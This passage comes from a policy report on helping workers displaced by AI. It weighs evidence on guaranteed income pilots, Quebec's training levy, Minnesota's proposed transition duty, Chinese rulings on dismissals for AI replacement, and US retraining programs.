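The longest-running evidence from an entire population comes from Alaska, which since 1982 has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part time rose by about 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent part of the dividend on local services, creating jobs that offset any reduction in people's desire to work.

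That mechanism is encouraging for a town that has lost a large employer, since cash supports local demand as well as households. But the dividend is small. It was $1,606 in 2019, or $134 a month, according to Vivalt and colleagues, compared with $1,000 a month in OpenResearch's trial. A family of four would have received $6,424, which is useful but rarely enough for a parent to give up a job. Alaska's economy also depends heavily on oil, so no combination of other states matches it exactly. The result shows that a modest permanent payment need not reduce employment, but it is little evidence about larger ones.

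An older Canadian experiment paid much more. In the 1970s, Manitoba and the federal government offered a guaranteed income to every family with a low enough income in the small town of Dauphin. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned, so people had less to gain from extra work than OpenResearch's recipients did. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that labor market participation fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed nearly a third of the fall to living in a town where everyone could claim, which may have made working less seem acceptable. If they are right, trials that scatter recipients across a big city will underestimate the effect of a program that covers a whole town.

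However, most of Dauphin's jobs still existed, and the town had not recently lost its main employer. No pilot has tested a guaranteed income in a place where a large share of workers lost their jobs at the same time.

### Ontario cancels its pilot

Ontario could have produced better evidence. In April 2017, Premier Kathleen Wynne's Liberal government announced a three-year basic income pilot in Thunder Bay, Lindsay and the Hamilton area. The province enrolled 4,000 people with low incomes to receive payments and 2,000 for comparison. Lindsay was especially useful because about a tenth of its 20,000 residents received payments, enough for researchers to look for effects on the whole town.

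A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, and a couple up to C$24,027. The province reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings, as in Dauphin. A single person earning C$20,000 would therefore have received C$6,989, and payments would have stopped at earnings of about C$34,000.

Ontario's pilot offered little to workers who had just lost a steady job, because it deducted federal Employment Insurance from its payments dollar for dollar. Employment Insurance replaces 55% of covered earnings, so a single person laid off from a job paying more than about C$31,000 would have received nothing from the pilot until the federal benefits ran out. An unemployed graduate could have received the full payment.

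Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won the provincial election in June 2018. During the campaign they had indicated that they would let the pilot continue, but on July 31 they announced that they were ending it. Lisa MacLeod, the responsible minister, called the program expensive and unsustainable. Recipients had signed up for three years, and some had enrolled in college or moved to better housing on that basis. Four of them asked a court to overturn the decision, but the court declined to intervene in how the government spent public money. The last payments went out in March 2019, so no one received them for a full two years.

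The official evaluation ended too, before researchers could compare the 4,000 recipients with a comparison group of 2,000. The best-known substitute is a survey of 217 former recipients in the Hamilton and Brantford area by researchers at McMaster University. About three-quarters of those who had worked before the pilot kept working during it, and many of those who stopped went back to school. Respondents volunteered after losing the payments. Some people leave jobs in any two-year period, and without a comparison group the researchers could not tell how many left because of the money.

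A change of government can end a guaranteed income program partway through, as happened in Ontario. This is a risk for displaced workers who use the payments to retrain, because they may need the full payment period to complete a degree. Paying the whole sum into a protected fund at the start would reduce that risk, although the government would have to find all the money at once.

### Paying quickly, without asking about AI

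Supporters argue that averages over several years underestimate what cash does in an emergency. *Guaranteed Income*, published by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such programs, reports that homelessness among young people leaving foster care in New York City fell from 13% to 1% within a year. It also cites a 41% reduction in parole violations among people who received cash after leaving prison. Losing a job is similarly disruptive, and a payment in the first month might prevent an eviction that more generous help six months later could not reverse.

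This argument has some force, because well-being improved most clearly during the first year in both the Stockton and OpenResearch pilots. A program can also prevent hardship without increasing employment. But young people leaving foster care often have no savings or family to rely on. A programmer with several months of severance pay faces a less immediate crisis, while a call-center agent in Florida, where unemployment benefits are low, may be close to crisis.

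Guaranteed income also doesn't depend on why someone lost a job. The insurer's 60 claims processors, for example, would not have to prove which 30 of them lost their jobs to technology. An agency with bank details and an approved list of recipients can send money within days, though setting up a program takes much longer. In some states, Republican lawmakers have pushed back against local pilots, according to Medill on the Hill's *As cities test guaranteed income, congresswoman pushes for federal pilot* (2025).

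However, because applicants don't have to prove why they need help, everyone who meets the other conditions would get the money, and few local budgets could cover them all. Governments have therefore drawn lots or limited eligibility to groups they consider especially vulnerable, so an office worker displaced by AI would rarely qualify. California's first state-funded program has spent $35 million over five years on pregnant people and former foster youth, reaching just over 2,000 participants, according to the Economic Security Project.

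A lottery is also poor insurance against job loss. Stockton chose all its recipients before February 2019, so a resident who lost a job when the pandemic began a year later could not join. To protect people from unpredictable job losses, a city would have to keep enrollment open and pay people when their income fell. It could accept a new unemployment claim as proof for most workers, but it would need another test for freelancers, such as a sharp fall in invoices, and for graduates who have never been hired, such as six months of registered job searching.

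## Can a government make employers retrain or keep workers?

A government can require employers to spend money on training, offer workers other work before cutting their jobs, or give a good reason for a dismissal. Unlike unemployment benefits and cash payments, these duties apply while the worker still has a job. Quebec has required spending on training since the 1990s. Minnesota lawmakers proposed a paid transition period in 2026. Tribunals in Beijing and Hangzhou have ruled that replacing a worker with AI did not by itself justify a dismissal.

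### Quebec's 1% rule

Quebec passed its training law in 1995, after a tax credit for training had produced mixed results. An employer with a yearly payroll above C$2 million must now spend at least 1% of it on eligible training, according to Revenu Québec's *Contribution to the Workforce Skills Development and Recognition Fund*. An employer that spends less pays the difference into a provincial fund, which supports training elsewhere. The law covers companies and public employers such as cities, hospitals and schools.

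A company with a payroll of C$6 million, for example, must spend C$60,000 on training. If it spends only C$35,000, it owes the fund the remaining C$25,000. The first C$60,000 of training therefore costs the company nothing extra, because it would otherwise owe the fund the same amount. The law gives it no incentive to spend more than that.

The sum is small compared with the cost of preparing someone for a new occupation. For a worker who earns C$60,000, 1% is C$600 a year. The employer also chooses who gets the training, so it could spend the whole amount on managers and then replace its clerks with software. *Avis en faveur d’une réforme de la Loi favorisant le développement* (2025), from the Ordre CRHA, Quebec's professional body for human resources advisers, suggests quotas for broad job categories, or financial incentives, to spread training more evenly.

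Because the duty depends on payroll, it also shrinks when a company automates. If the company in the example cut a fifth of its payroll, its required spending would fall from C$60,000 to C$48,000.

### More training, or different training?

About 90% of the employers covered by the law spend the required 1%, according to the Ordre CRHA. That doesn't show how much training the law adds, since many would train their staff anyway. Better evidence comes from the employers Quebec exempted when it raised the payroll threshold from C$250,000 to C$1 million in 2004, and to C$2 million in 2015.

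*Rapport d’évaluation* (Savard and Blais, 2020), a study for Quebec's employment ministry, used surveys about 2014 and 2018 to compare employers that no longer had to spend the 1% after the 2015 change with employers whose obligations had stayed the same. The released employers became 14 to 17 percentage points less likely to offer structured training. Among employers with more similar payrolls, the fall was 10 to 14 points. The law had apparently led many smaller employers to offer courses they would not have offered otherwise.

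But the surveys counted only planned training, such as courses and workshops, and left out what people learn informally from colleagues and supervisors. The economist Benoit Dostie studied how the 2004 change affected both kinds in *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (2012). He compared medium-sized workplaces with smaller and larger ones in Quebec, and with workplaces in Ontario, which had no such law. After the change, the share of staff receiving classroom training in the medium-sized workplaces fell by about 7 percentage points relative to the others, and the share receiving on-the-job training rose by about 11 points.

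Dostie concluded that the law had not increased training overall. Employers had replaced informal teaching with classes that counted toward the 1%, and they switched back when they no longer had to comply. His estimates are fairly imprecise and rely on a single survey year after the change. They also count people rather than hours, so a week-long course has the same weight as an afternoon with a supervisor.

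His result is compatible with the ministry's, because a law can increase formal courses without increasing the total amount of training. Other research also suggests that formal courses replaced informal training. Gagnon and Smith, in *The Effects of a Training Levy on Training Characteristics and Outcomes*, found that employers in Quebec provided much less on-the-job training than those in the rest of Canada and used outside trainers more. *Employee Training in Canada*, which compared surveys from 1994 and 2003, found that the law had no effect on how many men received training from their employers. More women received it, but the increase was too large for the law to explain.

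Replacing informal training with formal training could help someone whose job is at risk, even if the employer provides no more training overall. A new employer would value an outside certificate in bookkeeping software, but might not value a supervisor's lessons in another company's procedures. Small businesses, however, often rely on informal training. FCEI's *La formation des employés en entreprise* (2026), a report from a lobby group for small firms, found that 38% of the Quebec owners it surveyed offered only informal training, and 9% only formal training. Owners value informal training because it is quick and directly useful in the business, which are good reasons if they plan to keep the worker.

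*Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement* (2026), a review of the law after 30 years, found a clear effect on formal training but no studies of the training's quality or its effect on productivity.

The law probably adds the least training at companies installing AI. Savard and Blais found that employers introducing new technology were more likely to train their staff. After 2015, training fell more sharply among employers that had not innovated and had fewer skilled workers. About a fifth of the employers that offered training said in the survey that it had prevented a layoff. This is only their own judgment, but it suggests training sometimes keeps people in work.

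The law can also help people who have not yet found their first job. Since 2016, Quebec has been able to use the fund to train future workers and to give employers extra credit for activities such as internships. Few of the other measures governments have considered give companies a reason to take on beginners.

### Ninety days in Minnesota

Minnesota Legislature's proposed *SF 4576* (2026) was aimed at specific workers whose jobs were about to disappear. It would have required employers with the equivalent of at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced ten workers or 10% of a unit or department, whichever was less. In a small team, displacing one person could trigger the requirement, compared with at least 50 under California's new law.

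During the 90 days, the employer would have had to keep the worker on or pay equivalent wages. It would also have had to pay for a state-approved retraining program, and it could have dismissed the worker only for just cause.

The 90 days would have started on the date of the notice, so the transition would have added no time to the notice period. An employer that planned ahead could have had people do their old jobs between classes, paying extra mainly for the course and the working hours spent on it. But if the AI system was already doing the work, the employer would have paid workers for 90 days while they produced little. That would be about $10,400 for the customer-service agent on $42,000 a year in the earlier example, and $29,600 for the programmer on $120,000.

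Minnesota's bill would have encouraged, but not required, employers to offer displaced workers another job. It exempted an employer if the worker moved to a position with the same or similar pay and benefits. The spring draft of California's SB 951 went further by giving displaced workers the right of first bid on other jobs in the company. In Minnesota, an employer with no suitable vacancy could have dismissed the worker on day 91. Three months is long enough for a short software course or a commercial driving license, but not for a nursing qualification.

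An employer that gave no notice could have owed each worker up to 90 days of back pay and benefits, and faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Any violation would have excluded it from state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. A company that depends on state subsidies could have lost much more money from this exclusion than from the penalty.

The Minnesota Senate's labor committee approved an amended version of SF 4576 on April 7, 2026, and sent it to another committee. LegiScan's *MN SF4576* (2026) listed no further action as of late June. A House committee held only an informational hearing on the companion bill, HF 4369. The legislature adjourned in May without passing either bill, and neither carries over to the legislature that meets in January 2027.

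### Why such duties rarely pass

Party politics was one obstacle in Minnesota. Both of the bill's Senate sponsors were Democrats, and the House was split 67–67, so the bill needed Republican votes to pass there. But California's legislature removed the right of first bid and the limit on dismissals from SB 951 before passing it, even though Democrats have large majorities in both houses.

A more general obstacle is that employment in every US state except Montana is normally "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, or for no reason. Unlike a reporting rule, a just-cause rule restricts that freedom, even if only for 90 days, and business groups have reason to fear that lawmakers will extend the restriction later.

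The costs of such a duty are also easier to see than the benefits. A company can estimate the wages it would owe and warn that it will hire in another state. Most people who would benefit don't yet know they will lose their jobs, so they have little reason to lobby for the bill.

Duties that apply only to AI layoffs also bring back the dispute over which layoffs AI caused, and workers are more likely to sue over it when 90 days' pay is at stake. By August 2026, most of the state proposals that MultiState reviewed called for studies of AI's effects on jobs rather than restrictions or penalties, and proposed taxes on displacement had made little progress.

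New Jersey's 2020 severance law requires a covered employer to give each worker it lays off in a mass layoff a week's pay for every full year of service, whatever the reason. A customer-service agent earning $42,000 a year with ten years' service would get about $8,100 without having to prove that AI caused the layoff.

### Two dismissals in China

In China, by contrast, an employer generally needs a legally recognized reason to dismiss a worker. Under the national Labor Contract Law, one such reason is a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based. The change must make the contract impossible to perform, and the employer must first try to agree on new terms with the worker. If they cannot agree, the employer can end the contract with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, and must also pay severance. The outcomes of the Beijing and Hangzhou cases both depended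 on whether adopting AI counted as such a change.

In December 2025, Beijing's human resources bureau published the case of a worker surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company. The company switched to automated collection using AI, closed the department and dismissed Liu. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, so the change was foreseeable and within its control. The panel said that by dismissing Liu, the company had made the worker bear the risk of its own decision.

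A worker in Hangzhou surnamed Zhou checked the output of a company's large language model. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that AI took over the job and the company offered Zhou a lower-level one at 15,000 yuan a month. This was a 40% pay cut, according to CGTN (2026), so Zhou had been earning about 25,000 yuan a month. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, about a year of Zhou's old salary.

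Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more and won. The company took the case to a district court in August 2025 and lost, then lost again at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. The intermediate court said the company's reasons did not amount to "business downsizing or operational difficulties" or make it "impossible to continue the employment contract" (OPB, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026).

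Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment* summarizes the ruling as finding that companies cannot dismiss employees solely to replace them with AI. In practice, the ruling makes such dismissals more expensive but doesn't necessarily prevent them. Under Chinese law, a worker who is dismissed unlawfully can ask for reinstatement, but Zhou wanted more compensation instead. Without reinstatement, the employer generally owes twice the normal severance and can keep using the software.

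Chinese law also has a separate procedure for layoffs of at least 20 people, or at least 10% of a company's staff. Major technological innovation is one of the permitted grounds, but only if the employer still needs to cut jobs after changing workers' contracts. The employer must consult the union or the staff and report its plan to the local labor authorities. A company that replaced 30 reviewers at once could therefore have a stronger legal case than the one that replaced Zhou.

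Both rulings bind only the parties to them, because Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments the way courts in the United States often do. The Supreme People's Court issues "guiding cases" that other courts are supposed to consider, but the Hangzhou court released its ruling as a "typical case", which has less authority. Employers and lower courts in the city can still use the published ruling to judge how a similar dispute is likely to end. According to OPB, legal scholars welcomed the ruling as a reassuring signal while China's leaders are pushing industries to adopt AI.

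### Could an American city do the same?

Tribunals in Hangzhou and Beijing were interpreting a national law that requires employers to justify a dismissal. The United States has no equivalent for most private workers, so an American state or city that wanted such a rule would have to pass its own.

Montana is the only state without at-will employment. Since 1987, employers there have needed good cause to dismiss a worker who has completed a probationary period, but good cause includes a legitimate business reason. Replacing a worker with cheaper software would probably qualify, so the law offers little protection against job losses from AI.

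New York City has a stricter rule, but only for large fast-food chains. Since 2021, they have needed just cause or a "bona fide economic reason" to dismiss a worker who has completed probation. A technological change counts as an economic reason only if the employer makes it in response to a fall in production, sales or profit. A busy restaurant would therefore struggle to justify laying off cashiers because it had installed ordering kiosks. This is close to the reasoning in Hangzhou, though New York adopted its rule before ChatGPT existed.

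Extending the rule to offices would protect far more of the jobs that AI can do. The Secure Jobs Act, a city council bill introduced in 2022, would have required just cause for dismissals across most of the private sector, but it did not pass before the council's session ended in 2023. In October 2026, union leaders and whistleblowers testified at a hearing on AI's threat to workers as the city moved toward new regulation, according to WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence ‘Threatens’ Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026).

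### Does costly dismissal discourage hiring?

Employers argue that they will hire fewer people if they can't easily let them go. Suppose a Minnesota company wants to hire a customer-service agent for $42,000 a year but sees a one-in-five chance that AI will soon take over the job. If it expects to pay 90 days' wages for no work in that case, the duty adds about $2,100 to the expected cost of hiring, or 5% of the first year's pay. Some companies would still hire the agent, and others would wait. The duty also makes employers slower to dismiss existing staff, so in theory total employment could rise or fall.

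Evidence from the United States suggests that limits on dismissal usually have a small effect on employment, but can reduce it. From the 1970s onward, state courts adopted exceptions to at-will employment at different times. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab used those differences to estimate the effect of each exception. One exception allowed workers to sue if an employer had implicitly promised job security, for instance in a staff handbook. It reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. Two other exceptions had no clear effect. A rule against dismissing workers because of AI could have a larger effect in occupations where employers expect to automate soon, because they would be more likely to have to pay.

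The related claim that job protection speeds up automation has mixed support. Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007) that American factories used more capital per worker after courts adopted such exceptions. That could mean employers bought machines to avoid hiring people, but they also found strong employment growth, which doesn't fit that explanation, and they called their results tentative. Silvio Traverso, Massimiliano Vatiero and Enrico Zaninotto compared 19 Western countries in *Robots and Labor Regulation* and found that industries adopted fewer robots where dismissal rules were stricter. One possible reason is that a robot saves a company less money if the company has to keep paying the workers it replaces.

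AI software may differ from robots and factory equipment because a company can often subscribe to it with little upfront investment. The company can then cut positions without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who quit or retire. A strict dismissal rule would make this more attractive. It would protect a 45-year-old claims processor, but a 22-year-old might not be hired for the same job, adding to the fall in hiring of young people.

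Supporters reply that employers make these decisions without counting the costs to anyone else. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early 1980s, when the state's heavy industry was shrinking. Years later, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have had they kept their jobs. A similar loss for the customer-service agent would be $10,500 a year. If software saved the employer $5,000 a year, the employer would gain even though the agent lost more than twice that amount. The state would also pay unemployment benefits and collect less tax, and the agent would spend less at local shops.

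The Pennsylvania figure is probably too high for many people displaced by AI, especially those who are young or live in a city with plenty of employers. But the argument holds whenever a layoff imposes substantial costs on people who have no say in it. It supports charging employers part of those costs more than it supports having a court judge their reasons for the layoff. If severance is a fixed payment, the company knows the amount in advance and can still go ahead with a layoff that saves enough money. Under a just-cause rule, the company may not know what it owes until after a lawsuit, and the worker may wait just as long for the money, as Zhou's case illustrates.

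## Does public retraining get displaced workers into better jobs?

Severance gives displaced workers some time, but those whose whole occupation is shrinking also have to learn different work. In the United States, public money for retraining comes mainly through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million periods of WIOA participation and found that only about 5% included training. The rest involved lighter help, such as job matching and career advice.

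One-to-one help from job center staff has better evidence than training does. In a national trial, this help raised earnings, while access to training money produced no measurable further gain within 30 months. Sectoral training, which employers in one industry help to design, has done much better in trials, but its providers accept only a minority of applicants.

### From a layoff notice to a classroom

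Suppose an insurer files a WARN notice covering the customer-service agent from the earlier examples, who earns $42,000 a year. The state's rapid-response team visits the office and directs the staff to a local job center. If the layoff is too small to require a notice, the agent will probably have to find the job center without help.

Anyone can use a job center's listings and computers, but a caseworker has to approve training. Under federal law, the caseworker must judge that the worker is unlikely to return to similar pay with job-search help alone and can finish a course. The course must lead to an occupation in demand locally or somewhere the worker is willing to move. Any other grants the worker qualifies for are generally used first.

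The local workforce board then issues a voucher, called an Individual Training Account. The agent can spend it with any provider on the state's approved list, such as a community college or a truck-driving school. Choosing well is hard because the system offers more than 75,000 programs without comparable figures on how their students fare, according to research that Jacobs and Canedy cite. About 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or an average of $2,500 each. That might pay for a short certificate course but only a small part of a nursing degree.

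During an approved course, the agent can generally keep collecting unemployment benefits without looking for work. In California and New York those benefits normally last 26 weeks, so finishing a longer course requires savings, a working partner or a part-time job.

Graduates who have never had a job can apply too, since WIOA's program for adults doesn't require a layoff. But the program gives priority to people on public assistance and others with low incomes, so a graduate living with well-off parents may not get a voucher.

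### What the national trial found

WIOA replaced the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) but left its main programs for adults and displaced workers largely unchanged. The best evidence on them comes from a randomized trial that the research firm Mathematica ran for the Department of Labor. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the firm randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centers to three levels of service. One group could use only basic services. Another could also get one-to-one help from staff, such as skills assessments and job-search advice. The third could get all of this and apply for training money. Mathematica had also picked the study's 28 local areas at random, so the results apply to the country as a whole.

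One-to-one help raised earnings over the follow-up period by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7% to 20%, depending on the source of the data, according to *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015). Access to training money did not raise earnings any further in the 30 months the trial covered.

That result is weaker evidence against retraining than it seems, because many people in the group without access to WIA training money took courses paid for in other ways. The trial therefore compared more training with somewhat less, not with none. People also earn less while they study, and 30 months leaves little time to make up the lost earnings. In the trial's final report, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) say the findings might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding, though they expect them to remain relevant under WIOA.

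Still, if a state has money for only one of the two, the trial supports hiring more job center staff. They cost less than courses and can help people within days of a layoff. But a well-advised job seeker may take a job that another would have gotten. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in France by varying how many young, educated job seekers in each area received job-search help. Part of the gain came at the expense of other job seekers, mainly where jobs were scarce. Advice may therefore help least in a town that has just lost its largest employer.

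### Two verdicts on trade retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers displaced by trade, could pay for about two years of full-time training and provide weekly income support after unemployment benefits ran out, which is far more than a $2,500 voucher. It is the closest precedent for retraining workers displaced by AI, because it served people whose jobs were unlikely to return. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about it.

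*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. Participants earned much less at first because many were in class. By the fourth year they were nearly as likely to be working, but they still earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. Muhlhausen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that these results agreed with three earlier evaluations and that the program's benefits were too generous.

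Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* used records on about 300,000 displaced workers to compare those whose petitions for retraining aid happened to go to lenient federal investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, even though trainees gave up income at the start. The yearly gain shrank over time and disappeared by the tenth year.

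Hyman's comparison is more convincing because chance decided which investigator handled each case. Workers whom the government certified as harmed by trade had often lost jobs in collapsing local industries, so matching them with other claimants on age and past pay may not fully account for their worse prospects. Hyman also followed people for ten years, long enough for the benefits of a two-year course to appear. But the result covers training and income support together, so it doesn't show what training would achieve without that support.

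A state that judges an AI retraining program after a year or two could easily reach the earlier verdict again, because by then nearly all of the program's costs but few of its benefits will have appeared.

### Training for one industry

Sectoral programs train people for jobs that particular employers want to fill. The largest trial of this approach across several industries, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 low-income adults with four providers in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. Richard Hendra and colleagues at the research organization MDRC reported in *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (2016) that people with access to the program earned $1,945, or 14%, more in the second year than a randomly chosen control group. Results varied widely between providers. Per Scholas, which trained people for computer support jobs, raised earnings by about a quarter, while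 a provider that trained people for environmental cleanup had no clear effect.

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, trains people mostly for health care jobs, including nursing. In *Nine Year Gains* (2019), Anne Roder and Mark Elliott followed 410 applicants, about half of whom were randomly offered a place. In the ninth year, those offered a place earned roughly $5,200 more than the control group. The gain lasted unusually long, though the sample is small.

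A third program, Year Up, is relevant to people who can't find a first job. It gives young adults about six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often in a large company's technology or finance department. In a trial with about 2,500 participants, the program raised earnings by roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year for several years.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg, examines why these programs do better than vouchers. Earnings rose mainly because participants moved into better-paid industries and occupations, and less because more of them had jobs. A cashier who earned a recognized computer-support certificate could apply for jobs that had been out of reach. With a voucher, the cashier would have to guess which of many courses local employers respected.

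The programs also do a lot to stop people from dropping out. Project QUEST provides help with tuition, transport and child care, and regular meetings with a counselor. This costs more than a voucher. WorkAdvance spent about $5,200 to $6,700 per participant, and Project QUEST more than $10,000.

Providers also typically screen applicants by checking their reading and math, asking about their motivation and rejecting people who seem unlikely to finish. WorkAdvance's providers enrolled only about one in five applicants. In the trials, researchers assigned places at random only among applicants who had already passed the screening, so the control group was just as able and motivated. The programs' success therefore can't be explained by their picking people who would have done well anyway.

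Screening limits who can expect the same gain. The trials didn't test the programs on the four in five who didn't get in, and a public job center can't turn most people away. Screening may also help the programs work, because an employer who has hired several good trainees will be more willing to interview the next one. A state that relaxed the entry rules to expand quickly could lose some of employers' trust.

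Many office workers displaced by AI would pass such a screen, since they read well and have held steady jobs. They may still gain less than the people in these trials, most of whom had earned very little. A program that prepares people for $45,000 jobs can greatly raise a part-time cashier's pay, but a programmer who took one of those jobs would earn less than before.

### Results for workers exposed to AI

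Hyman, Lahey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). They matched participants in about 108,000 periods of training under WIOA and its predecessor, between 2012 and 2023, with similar people who had received only job-search help. The trainees most exposed to AI had typically worked as customer-service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. Among people from occupations with above-average exposure, those who trained earned about $1,470 (about 14%) more per quarter soon afterward. People from less exposed occupations gained somewhat more.

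How much workers gained depended on the occupation they trained for. Those who aimed for another occupation with high AI exposure gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for exposed workers. In a revised paper with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations. Courses in AI-related skills contributed less to the increase.

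A gain of 14% is hard to reconcile with a randomized trial that found none. The economy may explain part of the difference. Mathematica's trial began when unemployment was high, while the gains that Hyman and colleagues found came largely from recent years when employers were short of staff. Selection may also explain some of it. Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions make entry into training partly random, but caseworkers are supposed to approve people who seem able to finish a course, and those people might have earned more even without training. The groups they compared had similar earnings beforehand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

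Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic. They found that 45% of all WIOA participants returned to the industry they had left and 27% to the same occupation. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward, but they had entered with roughly half the pay of other participants, often after a setback, so some of that increase would have come anyway. Only 39% moved into jobs with less routine office work. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that this measure suits older kinds of automation better than AI, since it would count a move from routine clerical work into programming as a success even if AI threatens programming jobs too.

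Neither study offers much evidence about well-paid professionals. The average trainee in the study by Hyman and colleagues had earned about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars. Both datasets also end before companies could buy AI systems that do long tasks on their own.

Jacobs and Canedy found the best outcomes among apprentices, who earn a wage while they learn. Apprenticeships made up just 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and paid on-the-job training less than 10%. An apprenticeship needs an employer willing to take on a beginner. Electrical contractors may be willing, but companies that have stopped hiring junior programmers probably aren't.

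### Will the new job last long enough?

A course pays off only if the new job lasts until the higher wages have covered the cost of the course (C) and the pay lost during training (L). If the worker earns G more per year in the new job, that takes (C + L) ÷ G years.

If the customer-service agent could otherwise have returned quickly to a $42,000 job, the agent might lose $10,500 to $21,000 in pay by retraining, because trainees in the study by Hyman and colleagues stayed in the program one to two quarters longer than the people they were matched with. The average voucher adds another $2,500 to the cost. A 14% gain in pay would be worth $5,880 a year, so the course would take between 2.2 and 4 years to pay off.

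If there is a chance, h, each year after the first that AI wipes out the gain for good, the expected total gain over n years is G × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] ÷ h. This total cannot exceed G ÷ h, however long the agent works.

| Extra time out of work | Total cost | Break-even with no automation | With a 10% yearly risk | With a 20% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $13,000 | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.6 years |
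| 6 months | $23,500 | 4.0 years | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 12 months | $44,500 | 7.6 years | 13.4 years | Never |

Automation risk hardly affects the return on the three-month course but makes the year-long one a poor investment. Nobody knows the yearly risk for a given occupation, so short courses are the safer choice unless a longer one brings a much larger gain. The size of the gain matters as much as the risk. Without any automation, the six-month course would take about six years to pay off if the gain were $1,000 a quarter, and about two years if it were $3,000. If training adds nothing, as the randomized trial found, the course would never pay off.

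These figures include costs to everyone. The agent doesn't pay for the voucher, and unemployment benefits would replace about half of the lost wages in California or New York. Counting only the agent's own costs, the six-month course would break even in about 1.8 years. Because the public covers the rest, a course can be worthwhile for the worker even when it is a poor investment for the state.

The calculation also assumes that the old kind of job still exists, which may be its least realistic assumption. The programmer on $120,000 might think about training for two years as a nurse, a job that pays about $94,000 in the United States. If the programmer could take an $80,000 job now, the training would cost $160,000 in lost pay for a gain of $14,000 a year, and would take more than 11 years to pay off even with free tuition. If the best job available paid $42,000, the same training would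 pay off in less than two years. People should probably look hard for work before they commit to a long course, though their unemployment benefits may run out while they look.

Public training already leans toward jobs away from a desk, which AI can't easily do. Jacobs and Canedy found that 16% of trainees with recorded occupations became truck drivers, by far the largest group, and about 10% became registered or practical nurses. Truck drivers could also lose work to automation, since driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025. But a truck-driving course takes weeks, and a driver could recover its cost long before such trucks are common. Nursing takes longer to learn and looks safer. Local boards could use past trainees' wages to publish a similar comparison for each course they fund.

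### What governors have announced

Some governors are now trying to improve on this system with private money. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched the nonprofit RAISE US on June 25, 2026. It began with four states: Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It also had more than half of a planned $1 billion in multiyear commitments. By late October, after Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart joined, it had commitments of over $735 million, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). That is about as much as the country spends on WIOA vouchers in a year and a half.

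Most of RAISE US's budget will pay for pilot programs, which about 15 staff members and consultants will oversee, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The group works through governors because states generally control community colleges and can change what they teach. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes projects in two of the states. Arkansas is getting support for LAUNCH, an AI-based service that directs students and job seekers to courses and employers. Maryland plans to place more participants in its paid service-year program in health care and education, set up a competitive fund for new ways of helping people change careers, and help displaced workers start businesses.

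RAISE US also intends to test wage insurance, work sharing and incentives for companies to retrain staff instead of laying them off. Some of its plans, especially apprenticeships and courses tied to employers' hiring, resemble programs that have done well in trials. The evidence for others is weaker. Advice from a job center employee raised earnings in the national trial, but that doesn't show that advice from an AI system will.

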